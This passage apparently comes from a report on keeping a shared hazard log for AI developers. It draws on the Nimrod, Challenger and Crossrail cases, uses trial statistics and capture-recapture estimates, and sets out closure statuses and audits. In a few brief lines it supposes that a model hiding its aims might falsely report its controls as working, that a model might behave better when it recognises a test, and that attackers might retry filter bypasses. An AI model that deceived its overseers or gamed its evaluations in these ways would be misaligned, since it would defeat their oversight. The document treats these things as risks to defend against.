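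AI can also move the work elsewhere without reducing it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that by October its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but people had been able to review only about 6,000. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed for the Anthropic ledger. But Anthropic's scanning service leaves more of the checking to maintainers, and VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from the service did not describe vulnerabilities. If an AI tool sent control owners hundreds of doubtful warnings a month, they would soon stop reading them.

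False reassurance is more dangerous than a false alarm, because nobody follows it up. If an AI tool did all 28,800 checks and wrongly passed a stale entry in 1% of them, the log would gain 288 hidden mistakes a year. A model might also be a poor judge of entries about itself, because if it were hiding its real aims from its developer, it would have a reason to report that the controls on it were working. A model from another company would be safer, provided the custodian ran it on its own computers so that no member could read the others' confidential details.

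An AI tool could also repeat Crossrail's problem on a larger scale. If it tidied the wording of all 400 entries overnight, a log with only one automatically updated date per entry would show them all as newly reviewed. The tool should therefore be able to change the "last edited" date and mark an entry as possibly stale, but only a person should be able to record a review. An automated test could update the evidence date if people had approved the test beforehand and could see its full results.

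To find out how often the tool is wrong, people should recheck a random sample of the entries it passed. Three mistakes in a sample of 300 would suggest an error rate of about 1%, though with so few mistakes the true rate could easily be 2% or more. The custodian might tolerate that for minor hazards, but a person should check every entry in the top tier.

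## Closing an entry only when its controls are shown to work

Some reviews end in *closure*, the recorded decision that an entry needs no further action. Closing an entry saves the custodian hours of work and gives every member a reason to stop checking for the hazard. A mistaken closure can therefore do more harm than a stale entry. Official inquiries into the loss of a British military aircraft and an American space shuttle describe how people came to treat a deadly problem as resolved.

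### Nimrod: a handover with hazards still open

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot-air pipe in the lower fuselage. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which published its report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

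Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlap, because H73, the fire hazard from the hot-air pipe, was in both, so between 40% and 70% of the hazards still needed work.

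The customer didn't realise this. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much remained. Many of the open entries had only a vague recommendation for further work. The project team did not read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

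The project team later rated H73 as "Tolerable". *MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on aircraft safety cases, describes two errors in the evidence. The safety case relied on a system to detect and put out fires in the compartment around the pipe, but that compartment had no such system. It also described the pipe as in use only while the engines were starting, although crews routinely used it throughout a flight. The people who flew and maintained Nimrods could have corrected this, but very few knew the safety case existed.

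The record was accurate on the most important point, and anyone who looked up H73 could have seen that it was open. The people who signed relied instead on a presentation by the company that had done the work. In a shared log, whoever closes an entry should have to read it and its evidence, and sign to confirm that they have.

The evidence should also come from the system in use. An engineer who looked inside the compartment would have seen that it had no fire extinguisher. If a developer reports that a filter checks every answer from its model, somebody should send the live product a harmless test request and confirm that the filter catches the answer.

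### Challenger: a request recorded as a decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal it, and engineers already knew that hot gas had eroded the rings on earlier flights.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA's tracking system came to show the erosion problem as closed. In July 1985, after inspectors found that gas had eroded even the backup ring in one joint, NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, made the problem a "launch constraint". Managers then had to address it before each flight, but Mulloy waived the constraint for every flight that followed.

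In December, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center asked Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, to close problems open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, drew up a closure request with 17 reasons, some of which were plans for future tests. Thiokol acknowledged in its memo to NASA that a full solution would take some time. When the commission's chairman asked why anyone would close a problem they were still trying to fix, Russell replied that he had been asked to do it.

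On 18 December, staff at Marshall noted in the tracking system that they had received the contractor's closure. On 23 January, five days before the launch, they added that the problem was "considered closed". Mulloy and a colleague testified that this was a mistake. They said they had rejected Thiokol's request, but the staff who ran the system had entered the request as a decision. At the reviews before each flight, a quality representative normally received notice of any open problems and checked that managers addressed them. This time the representative received no notice about the O-rings because the system showed the problem as closed.

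The mistaken closure may not have changed the outcome. Mulloy had been waiving the constraint for six months and might well have waived it again if the entry had stayed open.

Thiokol's normal procedure was sound. Russell described how, when the company once found a loose bolt, its engineers changed their procedures, verified that the change worked, and only then closed the problem. For the O-rings, Thiokol offered plans instead of a verified repair.

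A shared log should keep the request for closure and the decision in separate fields, and the software should block closure of any entry without a named approver. An entry's age should never be a reason to close it. If the custodian's managers judged their staff by the number of old entries still open, the staff would have the same incentive to close them as Marshall's staff had.

### Who may ask and who may close

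SMP11, the defence procedure from ASEMS Online, recommends keeping a hazard open until somebody confirms that every mitigation is satisfactorily complete. Until then, any argument that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) is only provisional. For example, a control may depend on an operating procedure that nobody will write until long after the design is finished. In the meantime, the project should not use the equipment, even for a trial, unless it has formally declared the risk ALARP. SMP11 allows the armed forces to declare a risk ALARP while mitigations are outstanding, but only in exceptional cases and under strict guidelines.

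If an AI developer planned to give customers instructions for supervising an agent, the same rule would keep the entry open until those instructions existed. A pilot with live customer data would also have to wait until then. If the developer needed an exception, perhaps because the agent was helping defend hospitals against a current cyberattack, the log should show the missing control for as long as the exception lasts.

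Under SMP11, the administrator closes a hazard that turns out not to matter but never deletes it. The administrator marks it as "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and gives the justification. An engineer who later comes across the same hazard can then see why the project dismissed it, which isn't possible with the empty entries in the ETCS log.

Crossrail divided the life of an entry into seven stages.

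| Stage | Who acts | What they do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractor | Identifies a hazard | None yet |
| 2 | Contractor | Records it in the database | New |
| 3 | Crossrail | Checks that it is valid and not a duplicate | Usually Open |
| 4 | Contractor | Proposes controls, or asks to transfer one | Open |
| 5 | Crossrail | Reviews the evidence before each phase of the project | Resolved for that phase |
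| 6 | Contractor | Submits the final evidence | Closure Request |
| 7 | Crossrail | Accepts the evidence | Closed |

The fifth stage had up to five steps, from design and installation to trial running. According to James, "resolved for design" meant that the contractor had identified the necessary controls, and "resolved for installation" meant that it had implemented them. A control counted as implemented only after someone had verified the evidence that it met its safety requirement. Once Crossrail accepted the evidence for a phase, the database made that evidence read-only so the contractor couldn't change it later. If Crossrail rejected the evidence, the safety manager recorded the reasons. A Crossrail panel made the final decision in any dispute about closure.

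A contractor also had to state why the remaining risk was acceptable. It could rely on a code of practice, a comparison with a similar system or its own estimate of the risk, and it had to declare any safety requirement it had departed from. AI developers could give the same information. The custodian should be most sceptical about comparisons, because a developer can easily claim that a new model works like its last one, and that claim is hard to check.

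A shared log has no client with the power Crossrail had over its contractors. The custodian can refuse to mark an entry as closed, but it can't withhold payment or stop a launch. It could take over the review in the seventh stage and send disputes to a few specialists who don't work for any member.

A separate reviewer is not enough. In the Nimrod case, the customer and an independent adviser both signed off. In the Challenger case, the customer asked the contractor to close the problem. The reviewer needs a reason to say no, so the custodian should publish how many closure requests it rejects, and the log's independent assessor should examine a sample of those it grants.

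### Statuses that show how an entry closed

A single "closed" status would not distinguish a hazard that a developer has fixed from one it has decided to accept. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, avoids this problem when it tracks its safety recommendations. It can't force a railway or an aviation authority to follow a recommendation, so it publishes an assessment of how each recipient responded.

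*NTSB Recommendations* lists five open categories and eleven closed ones. One open category is for recommendations awaiting a response, and another is for those whose response the NTSB has yet to judge. The other three are for recommendations whose response it has judged: "Open, Acceptable Response", "Open, Acceptable Alternate Response" and "Open, Unacceptable Response". NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines an acceptable alternate response as a different plan that would achieve the same objective. The NTSB can also rate a response unacceptable because the recipient is taking too long.

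The NTSB's closed categories separate acceptable from unacceptable action, which the word "closed" alone would not show. Other categories cover recipients that did more than the board asked and recommendations that events have overtaken or newer recommendations have replaced. In July 2019 the NTSB (2019) announced eight closures from its list of most wanted improvements. Four recipients had taken acceptable action, one had taken acceptable alternate action, one had exceeded the recommendation and one had taken unacceptable action. A newer recommendation, which remained open, replaced the eighth. In 2025, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable.

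These categories show whether the recipient acted on the recommendation, but not how often the new measure works, which members of an AI log would most want to know. The six statuses below keep the NTSB's separation of good closures from bad ones and add a step for testing.

| Status | What it means | What the custodian needs to see | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control planned | An owner has agreed to put a control in place | The owner's agreement and a date | Open |
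| Control in place | The control is running in the configuration listed | Settings or records from the live system | Open |
| Control tested | Trials against this hazard have met a target set beforehand | The target, the method and the results of every run | Closed until the evidence expires |
| Risk accepted | The developer has decided to operate with a control that is missing, untested or below target | The role of the person accountable and an end date | Closed until the end date |
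| Not applicable | The condition cannot arise in this configuration | The reason, such as a missing tool | Closed while the reason holds |
| Superseded | Another entry now covers the hazard | The number of that entry | Closed, with a link |

A planned control needs a date because an entry could otherwise stay at "control planned" for years. This follows the practice of the CSB, the American board that investigates chemical accidents, which expects a written timetable before it rates a planned action as acceptable. An entry that nobody has assessed yet keeps its default label and has none of these six statuses.

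Each row of the applicability table should have its own status, because one developer may have tested a control that another is still planning. A developer may also have tested its controls for an internal trial but not for public release. The trial and the release would have separate rows, so members could follow Crossrail's phases without adding more statuses. Where a row depends on several controls, its status should be that of the weakest control the risk rating relies on.

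"Risk accepted" will probably be the most disputed label. A developer's reasons for accepting a risk belong in its local log, but other members need to see that it accepted the risk. Otherwise they might copy its system, believing that a control works. The label also makes it harder to repeat what the Nimrod project team did with H73, whose "Tolerable" rating looked much like the result of a proper assessment. For the same reason, "Not applicable" should cover only the rows that the applicability table marks "absent".

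At the top of each entry, the software should display a count, such as "six configurations: three tested, two accepted, one planned". Haddon-Cave repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, about safety cases that simply refer the reader to the hazard log to support the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated. With the count, readers could see at a glance when the log doesn't support that claim.

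### What a clean run of trials can show

For "control tested", members need to agree on how many trials are enough. The answer depends on how rare the failure has to be.

Suppose a control fails in a fraction p of all trials. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

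(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 300 trials, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A control that fails 1% of the time would still pass this test about once in 20 attempts.

| Trials without a failure | The true rate could be as high as | Failures per million uses at that rate |
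|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | About 1 in a million | 1 |

One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to about 2.1%. A developer that gets a failure may be tempted to repeat the test and submit only a run with no failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, running the 300-trial test five times gives about a 22% chance of at least one such run. The log should therefore include every run, and the developer should set the number of trials in advance.

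The developer should also set the target before testing, and base it on the harm. The hospital chain's model writes 2 million discharge notes a year, and 1 in 100 patients who receive a dangerous dose dies. To expect fewer than one death in ten years, the chain would need fewer than 1 dangerous note in 200,000. Showing this with trials alone would take 600,000 notes without a failure. If a doctor needed five minutes to check each note, checking them all would take 50,000 hours, or about 29 years of full-time work.

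The developer would do better to add a second control that is easier to test, such as ordinary software that compares each dose with the safe maximum for that drug. Programmers could check this software against every drug on the hospital's list. If the model wrote fewer than one dangerous dose in 1,000 notes, and the software missed fewer than one in 1,000 of those, a dangerous dose would reach a patient in fewer than one note in a million. Showing each of the two one-in-1,000 rates would take only about 3,000 trials without a failure.

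The multiplication is valid only if the second control is tested on the kinds of mistake that get past the first. NASA accepted damage to the first O-ring in a joint partly because it expected the second to hold, but cold weather could affect both. In Thiokol's 1985 bench tests, which the Challenger commission describes, a ring at 100°F (38°C) kept contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

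### Why trials of an AI model can mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent, and trials of a language model often aren't. Suppose a tester tries 30 tricks for getting past a filter and words each one in ten ways, making 300 prompts. If the filter detects a trick, it will probably catch all ten versions, and if it doesn't, it may miss all ten. In the extreme case, the tester has in effect run only 30 trials, so the limit is about 10%, not 1%. Sending one prompt 300 times is even worse if the model's settings make it give the same answer every time.

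A single fault can also invalidate a whole batch of tests. If an agent tries 500 times to send data out while the test network is down, all 500 attempts will fail, and the tester will learn nothing about the network block. To catch this, the tester should include a few attempts that ought to succeed, such as sending a harmless file to an approved site.

The rule also assumes that the trials represent real use. For example, the shuttle's O-rings suffered heat damage on only 3 of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F (19°C) or above, but on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. On the night before Challenger's last launch, managers compared temperatures only among the flights with damage and saw no pattern. Challenger then launched in colder weather than any earlier shuttle. For an AI filter, the untested condition might be a request in Welsh or a six-hour conversation. The evidence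 should list the conditions of the trials so that readers can see which ones nobody tried.

Attackers make the problem harder because they look for inputs that defeat a control, and they can try many times. If a filter lets through one attempt in 1,000, somebody who makes 1,000 varied attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and can then share the prompt that worked. For misuse hazards, members would learn more from knowing how many hours skilled testers spent trying to beat a control than how many random prompts were tried. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, in which case even a very large number of trials would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

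A result for one model does not carry over to the next. Further training can unintentionally change a model's answers, so the new model may fail on prompts that the old one handled safely. If the old model passed 300 trials and the new one has passed 30, the limit on the new model's failure rate is about 10%. The two sets of trials can't be added together because they measure different systems, but the old trials can still help developers decide what to test first.

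Even a small change can make earlier results a poor guide. NASA used pressurized air to check one type of booster joint for leaks. When it raised the pressure from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with O-ring problems in that joint rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds, the share was 88%. The air was blowing holes in the putty that protected the rings, and witnesses told the Challenger commission they had known of this effect. NASA accepted the higher pressure to make sure the joints passed the leak test.

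AI developers could make a similar mistake by training a model on the prompts they use to test it. The model would pass, but the test would no longer show how the model handles anything new. Developers should keep some test prompts out of training and replace any they have used to fix a problem.

### Bringing in outside testers

A developer's own test will be enough to close most entries if the custodian can see the method and every result. For hazards in the top two severity bands, someone outside the company should repeat at least part of the test, because an outsider may think of trials that the developer did not. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), for example, reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

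QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that a formally independent adviser provides little assurance if it doesn't do the work. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" rather than check what was happening in practice. An outside tester should therefore have access to the live system and choose some of the trials. The closure record should list the trials the tester ran and anything the developer did not allow them to examine.

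Testers should also try to make the control fail. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to be written to show that an aircraft was safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe. A tester who gets paid only for a pass, or who hopes to win the developer's next contract, will be tempted to set out to show that the control works. Members could reduce this pressure by paying testers from a common fund and letting the custodian assign them.

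There may not be enough outside testers to check the controls for every serious hazard. If six developers each needed a week of testing for each of 60 top-tier entries, the total would be 360 weeks, or about eight people working full time for a year. New models would then make some of the test results out of date. Testers could start with controls that several members rely on and controls that have never had an outside test. Members would have to leave the remaining entries at "control in place", which is accurate but less reassuring than closing them.

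### When to reopen an entry

Each kind of closure rests on something that can change, so each has its own reasons for reopening.

| Status at closure | What should reopen the entry |
|---|---|
| Control tested | The control fails in use, its evidence expires, or it fails more often than the test allowed for |
| Risk accepted | The end date passes, or one of the assumptions behind the decision proves wrong |
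| Not applicable | The developer adds a tool, permission or use that makes the condition possible |
| Superseded | The custodian withdraws the newer entry or narrows it so that it no longer covers the hazard |

When evidence expires after the release of a new model, the row should go back from "control tested" to "control in place" until someone repeats the test. A control failing in use is more serious, and the custodian should tell every member that relies on the same kind of control.

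The Nimrod fleet had such a warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227, nearly two years before the fire on XV230. Haddon-Cave concluded that this should have been a "wake up call". When one company records a failure in the shared log, the others should recheck their own systems, even if nobody was hurt.

Changes of use are easier to miss. *MASSC Issue 3* advises those responsible for an aircraft to define the operations and environment that its safety case covers, so they can tell when a new mission falls outside it. If one does, they should "cross-examine" the existing argument and evidence. An AI developer that has tested an agent on office documents should do the same before a customer connects the agent to a factory.

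Members can also use the failure rate to decide when to reopen an entry. Suppose a developer closed an entry after tests showed that a filter missed fewer than 1% of dangerous requests. Over the following month, staff find that it missed 6 out of 200 such requests. At a 1% failure rate, they would expect two misses, and the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 60. The tests probably did not represent real use, so the custodian should reopen the entry without waiting for somebody to get hurt.

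Reopening an entry should be much easier than closing one. Any member, outside researcher or assessor should be able to request it, with only a credible reason required. The custodian can reopen the entry the same day and investigate afterwards. This will cause some false alarms, and a company might use it to embarrass a competitor, so the custodian should record who asked and why. If the concern proved groundless, the custodian could close the entry again within days.

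A reopened entry should keep its number, its old evidence and the name of whoever approved the closure, so that the custodian can find other entries that the same person closed on similar grounds. The software should also notify everyone who cited the entry as closed in a safety case or a product release decision, because they may have no other reason to look at it again.

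## Checking whether the log is complete and used

A log can miss half the hazards even if every entry in it is accurate. Members can also maintain a log carefully but never act on it. The independent assessor is best placed to check for both problems.

### Estimating how many hazards are missing

An assessor can estimate the total number of hazards, including those missing from the log, by applying a method called capture-recapture to lists of hazards. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

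Suppose developer A lists 60 hazards for office agents, and developer B, working independently, lists 45. If 27 hazards are on both lists, B found 45% of A's hazards. Assuming that B also found 45% of all the hazards there are, its list of 45 implies a total of 100. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists and m for the number of hazards on both, the formula is:

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 45 / 27 = 100

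Between them, A and B know of 78 hazards (60 + 45 − 27), so about 22 are missing from both lists.

This is a rough figure. A common correction for small numbers, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives a total of 99, with a 95% range of about 82 to 116, so between 4 and 38 hazards could be missing. The estimate also doesn't show what the missing hazards are.

The range allows for chance but not for the larger problem that AI developers don't search independently. They read the same papers, train staff in similar ways and hire each other's employees. *STAR* (2024), a paper on testing language models by attacking them, warns that testers may focus on familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that their attacks often reflect their own backgrounds. Two similar teams will find and miss many of the same hazards, which makes m too large and the estimate too low.

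The error can be serious. Suppose there are 150 hazards, 50 well known and 100 obscure. Each developer finds 80% of the well-known ones and 10% of the obscure ones, which makes 50 hazards each. About 33 will be on both lists, nearly all of them well known. The formula gives a total of 76. Since the developers have found 67 hazards between them, the assessor would conclude that about 9 were missing, when the true number was 83.

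Other mistakes push the estimate up. If A concentrates on cyberattacks and B on weapons, their lists will hardly overlap, however thorough they are. Differences in wording have the same effect. In the first example, an assessor who missed 5 of the 27 matches would get a total of 123 instead of 100. Medical researchers have this problem when a patient's details contain a typing error on one list. *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches* (Seber, Huakau and Simmons, 2000) describes ways to estimate and allow for such errors.

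### How well the estimate has worked

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes how the British Ministry of Defence tried the method on two contractors competing to supply the same equipment. Independent safety auditors compared the contractors' hazard logs. Halfway through the competition, the logs had 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common. This gave an estimated total of 67.5 hazards, of which the contractors had together found 56. At the end, a second auditor, who had not seen the first results, counted 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. The estimated total was now about 47, of which the contractors had together found 46.

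The search looks nearly complete, but searching harder should not by itself lower the estimated total by 20. The designs may have improved, and the two auditors may have matched the hazards differently. The contractors also used similar techniques and worked to the same standard, so they may have missed the same hazards.

The comparison was still useful. One contractor had left out excessive vibration, and the other had left out inadequate ventilation. The ministry told the winning contractor about some of its possible omissions. The auditors also found that the contractors had given the same severity to only 23 of the 35 hazards they had both listed. Some of the differences had good reasons, such as one design using more toxic materials.

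Nobody knew the true number of hazards in that case, but software researchers have tested the method on documents with a known number of defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used experiments in which NASA professionals separately read requirements documents containing 15 to 29 defects. The estimates were generally too low. No version of the method was accurate enough to be useful with two or three readers. With three, one of the better versions gave estimates that were typically 27% too low.

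The formula for A and B uses only two lists, so it belongs in this unreliable group. For four or more readers, Briand and colleagues recommend a jackknife estimate, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. The assessor should therefore collect lists from at least four members. The simplest jackknife estimate multiplies the number of hazards that appear on only one list by (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of lists, and adds the result to the number of different hazards found. If six developers found 120 different hazards and 48 of them were on only one list, the estimated total would be 120 + 48 × 5/6 = 160.

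Even then, the method has rarely been used in practice. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most software studies evaluated the estimates and that reports of applying them were lacking. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* used defects that arose naturally in student projects. It found that the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still helped in deciding whether to inspect again.

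An assessor may also be unable to tell when an estimate is wrong. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from several incomplete logs. In one simulated setting, ranges meant to include the true number 95% of the time did so when records were matched by exact identification numbers, but only 40% of the time when they were matched by what each action did. Nothing in the results showed that the inexact matching had failed.

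Developers have good reason to search again when they estimate that many hazards are missing from the log, but a low estimate is weak evidence that the log is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that finding no risks when attacking an AI system to look for weaknesses does not mean that the risks are low, especially if testers had limited access. Older industries also miss hazards. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* found that three British projects identified at most 90% (a nuclear project), 73% and 67% of the hazards they should have.

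A different method may work better for automated tests that produce thousands of findings. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like a search for new species, and estimates how much remains undiscovered from what the tests have found so far. Under a simple rule from ecology, the chance that the next finding will be a new kind is roughly the share of findings whose kind has appeared only once. If 10 of 500 findings are the only ones of their kind, that chance is about 2%. The estimate covers only what those tests can find.

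### Scoring foresight

Once the log has existed for a year or two, the assessor can calculate its foresight score, the share of new incidents whose hazard was already in the log. Caseley and colleagues describe a similar measure by Suokas, who compared the hazards found by different identification techniques with those in accident reports. HAZOP, the workshop method based on prompt words, had identified 71% of the hazards in the reports.

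The assessor should use the log as it stood on the day before each incident, which the journal makes possible. Some matches will still be debatable. If an agent under test breaks into a supplier's computers, the assessor might score three entries like this:

| Entry before the incident | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in our test environment can reach outside systems | Full match | A developer that checked for this condition would have found the weakness |
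| An agent with access to confidential code can send data outside the company | Partial match | The same network block might have helped, but a developer could fix this and leave the test environment open |
| Agents may exceed their permissions | No match | It is too vague for anyone to check |

Two people should score each incident separately, because even experts disagree about what counts as a match. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared the results of two workshops on the same blood-thinning clinics in London. When two researchers first judged which risks matched, their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then added a category for partial matches and discussed the cases until they agreed.

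The assessor should publish two scores, one for full matches alone and one that includes partial matches, because giving each partial match half a point would hide these judgements. With 9 full matches, 5 partial matches and 6 misses among 20 incidents, the scores would be 45% and 70%. With so few incidents, the underlying rate of full matches could easily be anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds, so a small rise from one year to the next would mean little.

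The foresight score depends on which incidents come to light, and it can't cover a catastrophe that hasn't happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that American aviation's reporting systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. It warns that independent AI incident databases lack support from industry and government, and often lack the information people need to learn from an event. If members mainly report incidents they had foreseen, their score will be too high, so the assessor should include incidents that outsiders discovered.

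A full match also doesn't mean the log helped, because the developer may have ignored the entry or relied on a control that failed.

### Whether entries change anything

The simplest sign of disuse is that nobody opens the log. In HindSight (2017), an air-safety magazine, the intensive-care doctor Carl Horsley reported that 28% of the 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines in one organisation were out of date. Nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, even counting the times their own authors opened them. Horsley thought staff often wrote such documents to satisfy outside agencies, and that the organisation might use them to protect itself after an incident.

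Because a developer can open an entry without using it, the assessor should ask whether the entry changed a test, a safeguard or a release decision. In a year with 40 new entries, a developer might check its own systems for 30 of the hazards, find 12 of them, and make a change in response to 7. Those changes might be four new tests, two stronger filters and one delayed release.

For each change attributed to a log entry, the developer should show a dated record from outside the log, such as the test itself or the minutes of the release meeting. If the change came before the entry, the entry can't have caused it. The assessor should also ask the engineers how they first learned of the hazard, since they may have been planning the change before the entry was made. The ETCS log doesn't record such changes, but a shared AI log could record them from the first entry.

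A developer with good safeguards may check 30 entries and need to change nothing. Those checks still count as use of the log, so the assessor should record them separately from changes and not treat a low number of changes as a failure.

### Measures that are easy to game

Managers often prefer numbers the software can produce automatically, such as the number of entries or the share that are closed. Members could improve most of these numbers without making anything safer.

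| Measure | How a member could game it | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entries | Split one hazard into five, or submit trivial ones | How many entries led other members to check their systems |
| Closure rate | Accept risks instead of reducing them, or avoid opening difficult entries | The status of each closure, and how many pass a repeated test |
| Average age of open entries | Close an old entry and submit it again under a new number | The time since anyone first reported the hazard |
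| Reviews done on time | Record a review without reading the entry | Errors that the assessor finds in recently reviewed entries |
| Estimated completeness | Copy hazards from another member's list | Lists that members prepared separately |
| Foresight score | Submit vague entries that would fit almost any incident | Full matches only |
| Changes due to the log | Claim changes that were already planned | Dates, and the engineers' own accounts |

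The closure rate is probably the most misleading measure. One developer might close 80 of its 100 entries, 70 of them by accepting the risk. Another might close only 30 of 100, all after successful tests. The first developer has a much higher closure rate but far fewer hazards under control.

Copying could make the completeness estimate just as misleading. If developer B copied 20 hazards from A's list, B's list would grow from 45 to 65 and the overlap from 27 to 47. The estimated total would fall from 100 to 83. The two developers would still know of only 78 hazards, but the number missing would appear to fall from 22 to 5.

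Targets create similar temptations. Briand and colleagues note that if managers set a minimum number of defects for an inspection to find, inspectors may stop looking once they reach it. Members should therefore avoid tying fees, bonuses or the return of a bond to any single number in the table.

### Repeating the tests behind closed entries

An audit can find problems that these numbers hide. Once a year, the assessor could do the following:

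1. Choose closed entries at random from every member, with extra ones from the top two severity bands. Members shouldn't know in advance which entries the assessor will pick.
2. Try to repeat each test using only the shared log and the developer's local log. If the records don't explain how to do it, the entry fails.
3. Run the test on the current live system, and add some trials that the developer hasn't seen.
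4. Work in the other direction too, by choosing some failed evaluations and near misses from the developer's own files and checking whether they reached the log.

The last step matters because a sample of entries can't reveal a hazard that nobody entered. An entry closed by accepting a risk may have no test to repeat, so the assessor should check that the person named made the decision and that its assumptions still hold.

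If the assessor repeated the tests for 60 randomly chosen entries and none failed, the 3/n rule suggests that fewer than about 5% of such closures are unsound. If three failed, the best estimate would be 5%, but the true share could easily be anywhere from 2% to 14%. The assessor would need to analyse the extra high-severity entries separately, because including them would distort the result. At two days per entry, 60 tests would take one person about half a year.

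Other auditors already do some of this. The California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* (2025) reviewed 60 case files from the state's workplace safety agency and reported deficient processes and staff shortages. The University of Queensland's *Audit health and safety practices* provides for auditors to revisit the action plan from a closed audit.

Auditors of the log would need to repeat the tests as well as read the files. Research by Ben Hutchinson, discussed on the podcast The Safety of Work, examined 327 corrective actions from safety audits and found only a weak connection with physical safety improvements. According to the podcast's notes, audits can "fail silently" and leave people with false confidence. Repeating the tests makes this less likely, because a broken filter will let a test prompt through however good its paperwork is.

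### The "paper safety" objection

The log could still become "paper safety", a record that people produce to satisfy reviewers. This happened with the Nimrod safety case, which an independent adviser signed off without reading the reports, even though lives depended on the document.

*Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) uses the term "enabling device" for a document that lets work begin, for example by meeting a requirement in a contract. People may then believe they have managed the risks when they have only written about them, and start to manage the document instead. At an AI developer, people in a release meeting might check whether every hazard has an entry but never ask whether the controls work.

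Rae and Alexander (2017) identify a related problem in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, in which safety activities reassure people without good grounds. They find it in past accidents and in everyday safety work. Dekker (2024) traces the idea to Barry Turner, who argued in 1978 that the processes meant to prevent disasters can let risks grow unnoticed. *Artefacts of risk management*, in Risk & Regulation, examines when the need to account for risks in records such as risk registers starts to distract people from managing them.

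This is good evidence that paper safety exists, but weak evidence of how common it is. Hutchinson and colleagues' paper is theoretical, and studies of accidents concentrate on cases where the paperwork failed, because a log that prevented an accident would rarely lead to an inquiry.

*Culture follows structure*, from HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England, credits formal safety management with transformative reductions in harm in aviation, nuclear power and rail. HSSIB says these industries made it a regulatory requirement and named senior people as accountable. It adds that checks on controls should be honest and "not to produce comfort". This record supports careful hazard management in general, but not a voluntary log in particular. Those industries also improved their technology over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from safety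 management.

Feakins and colleagues answer the objection about paper safety by saying that documents should reflect risk management throughout a system's life. That also seems right for a hazard log. Without a log, developers would face many of the same hazards and would be less likely to notice that a control had no owner or test. But the objection is a strong reason not to let anyone cite an entry's existence as evidence of safety. An assessor can look for signs that a log is becoming mere paperwork.

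| What to look at | Working log | Ceremonial log |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of edits | Throughout the year, especially after tests and incidents | Mostly in the weeks before an audit |
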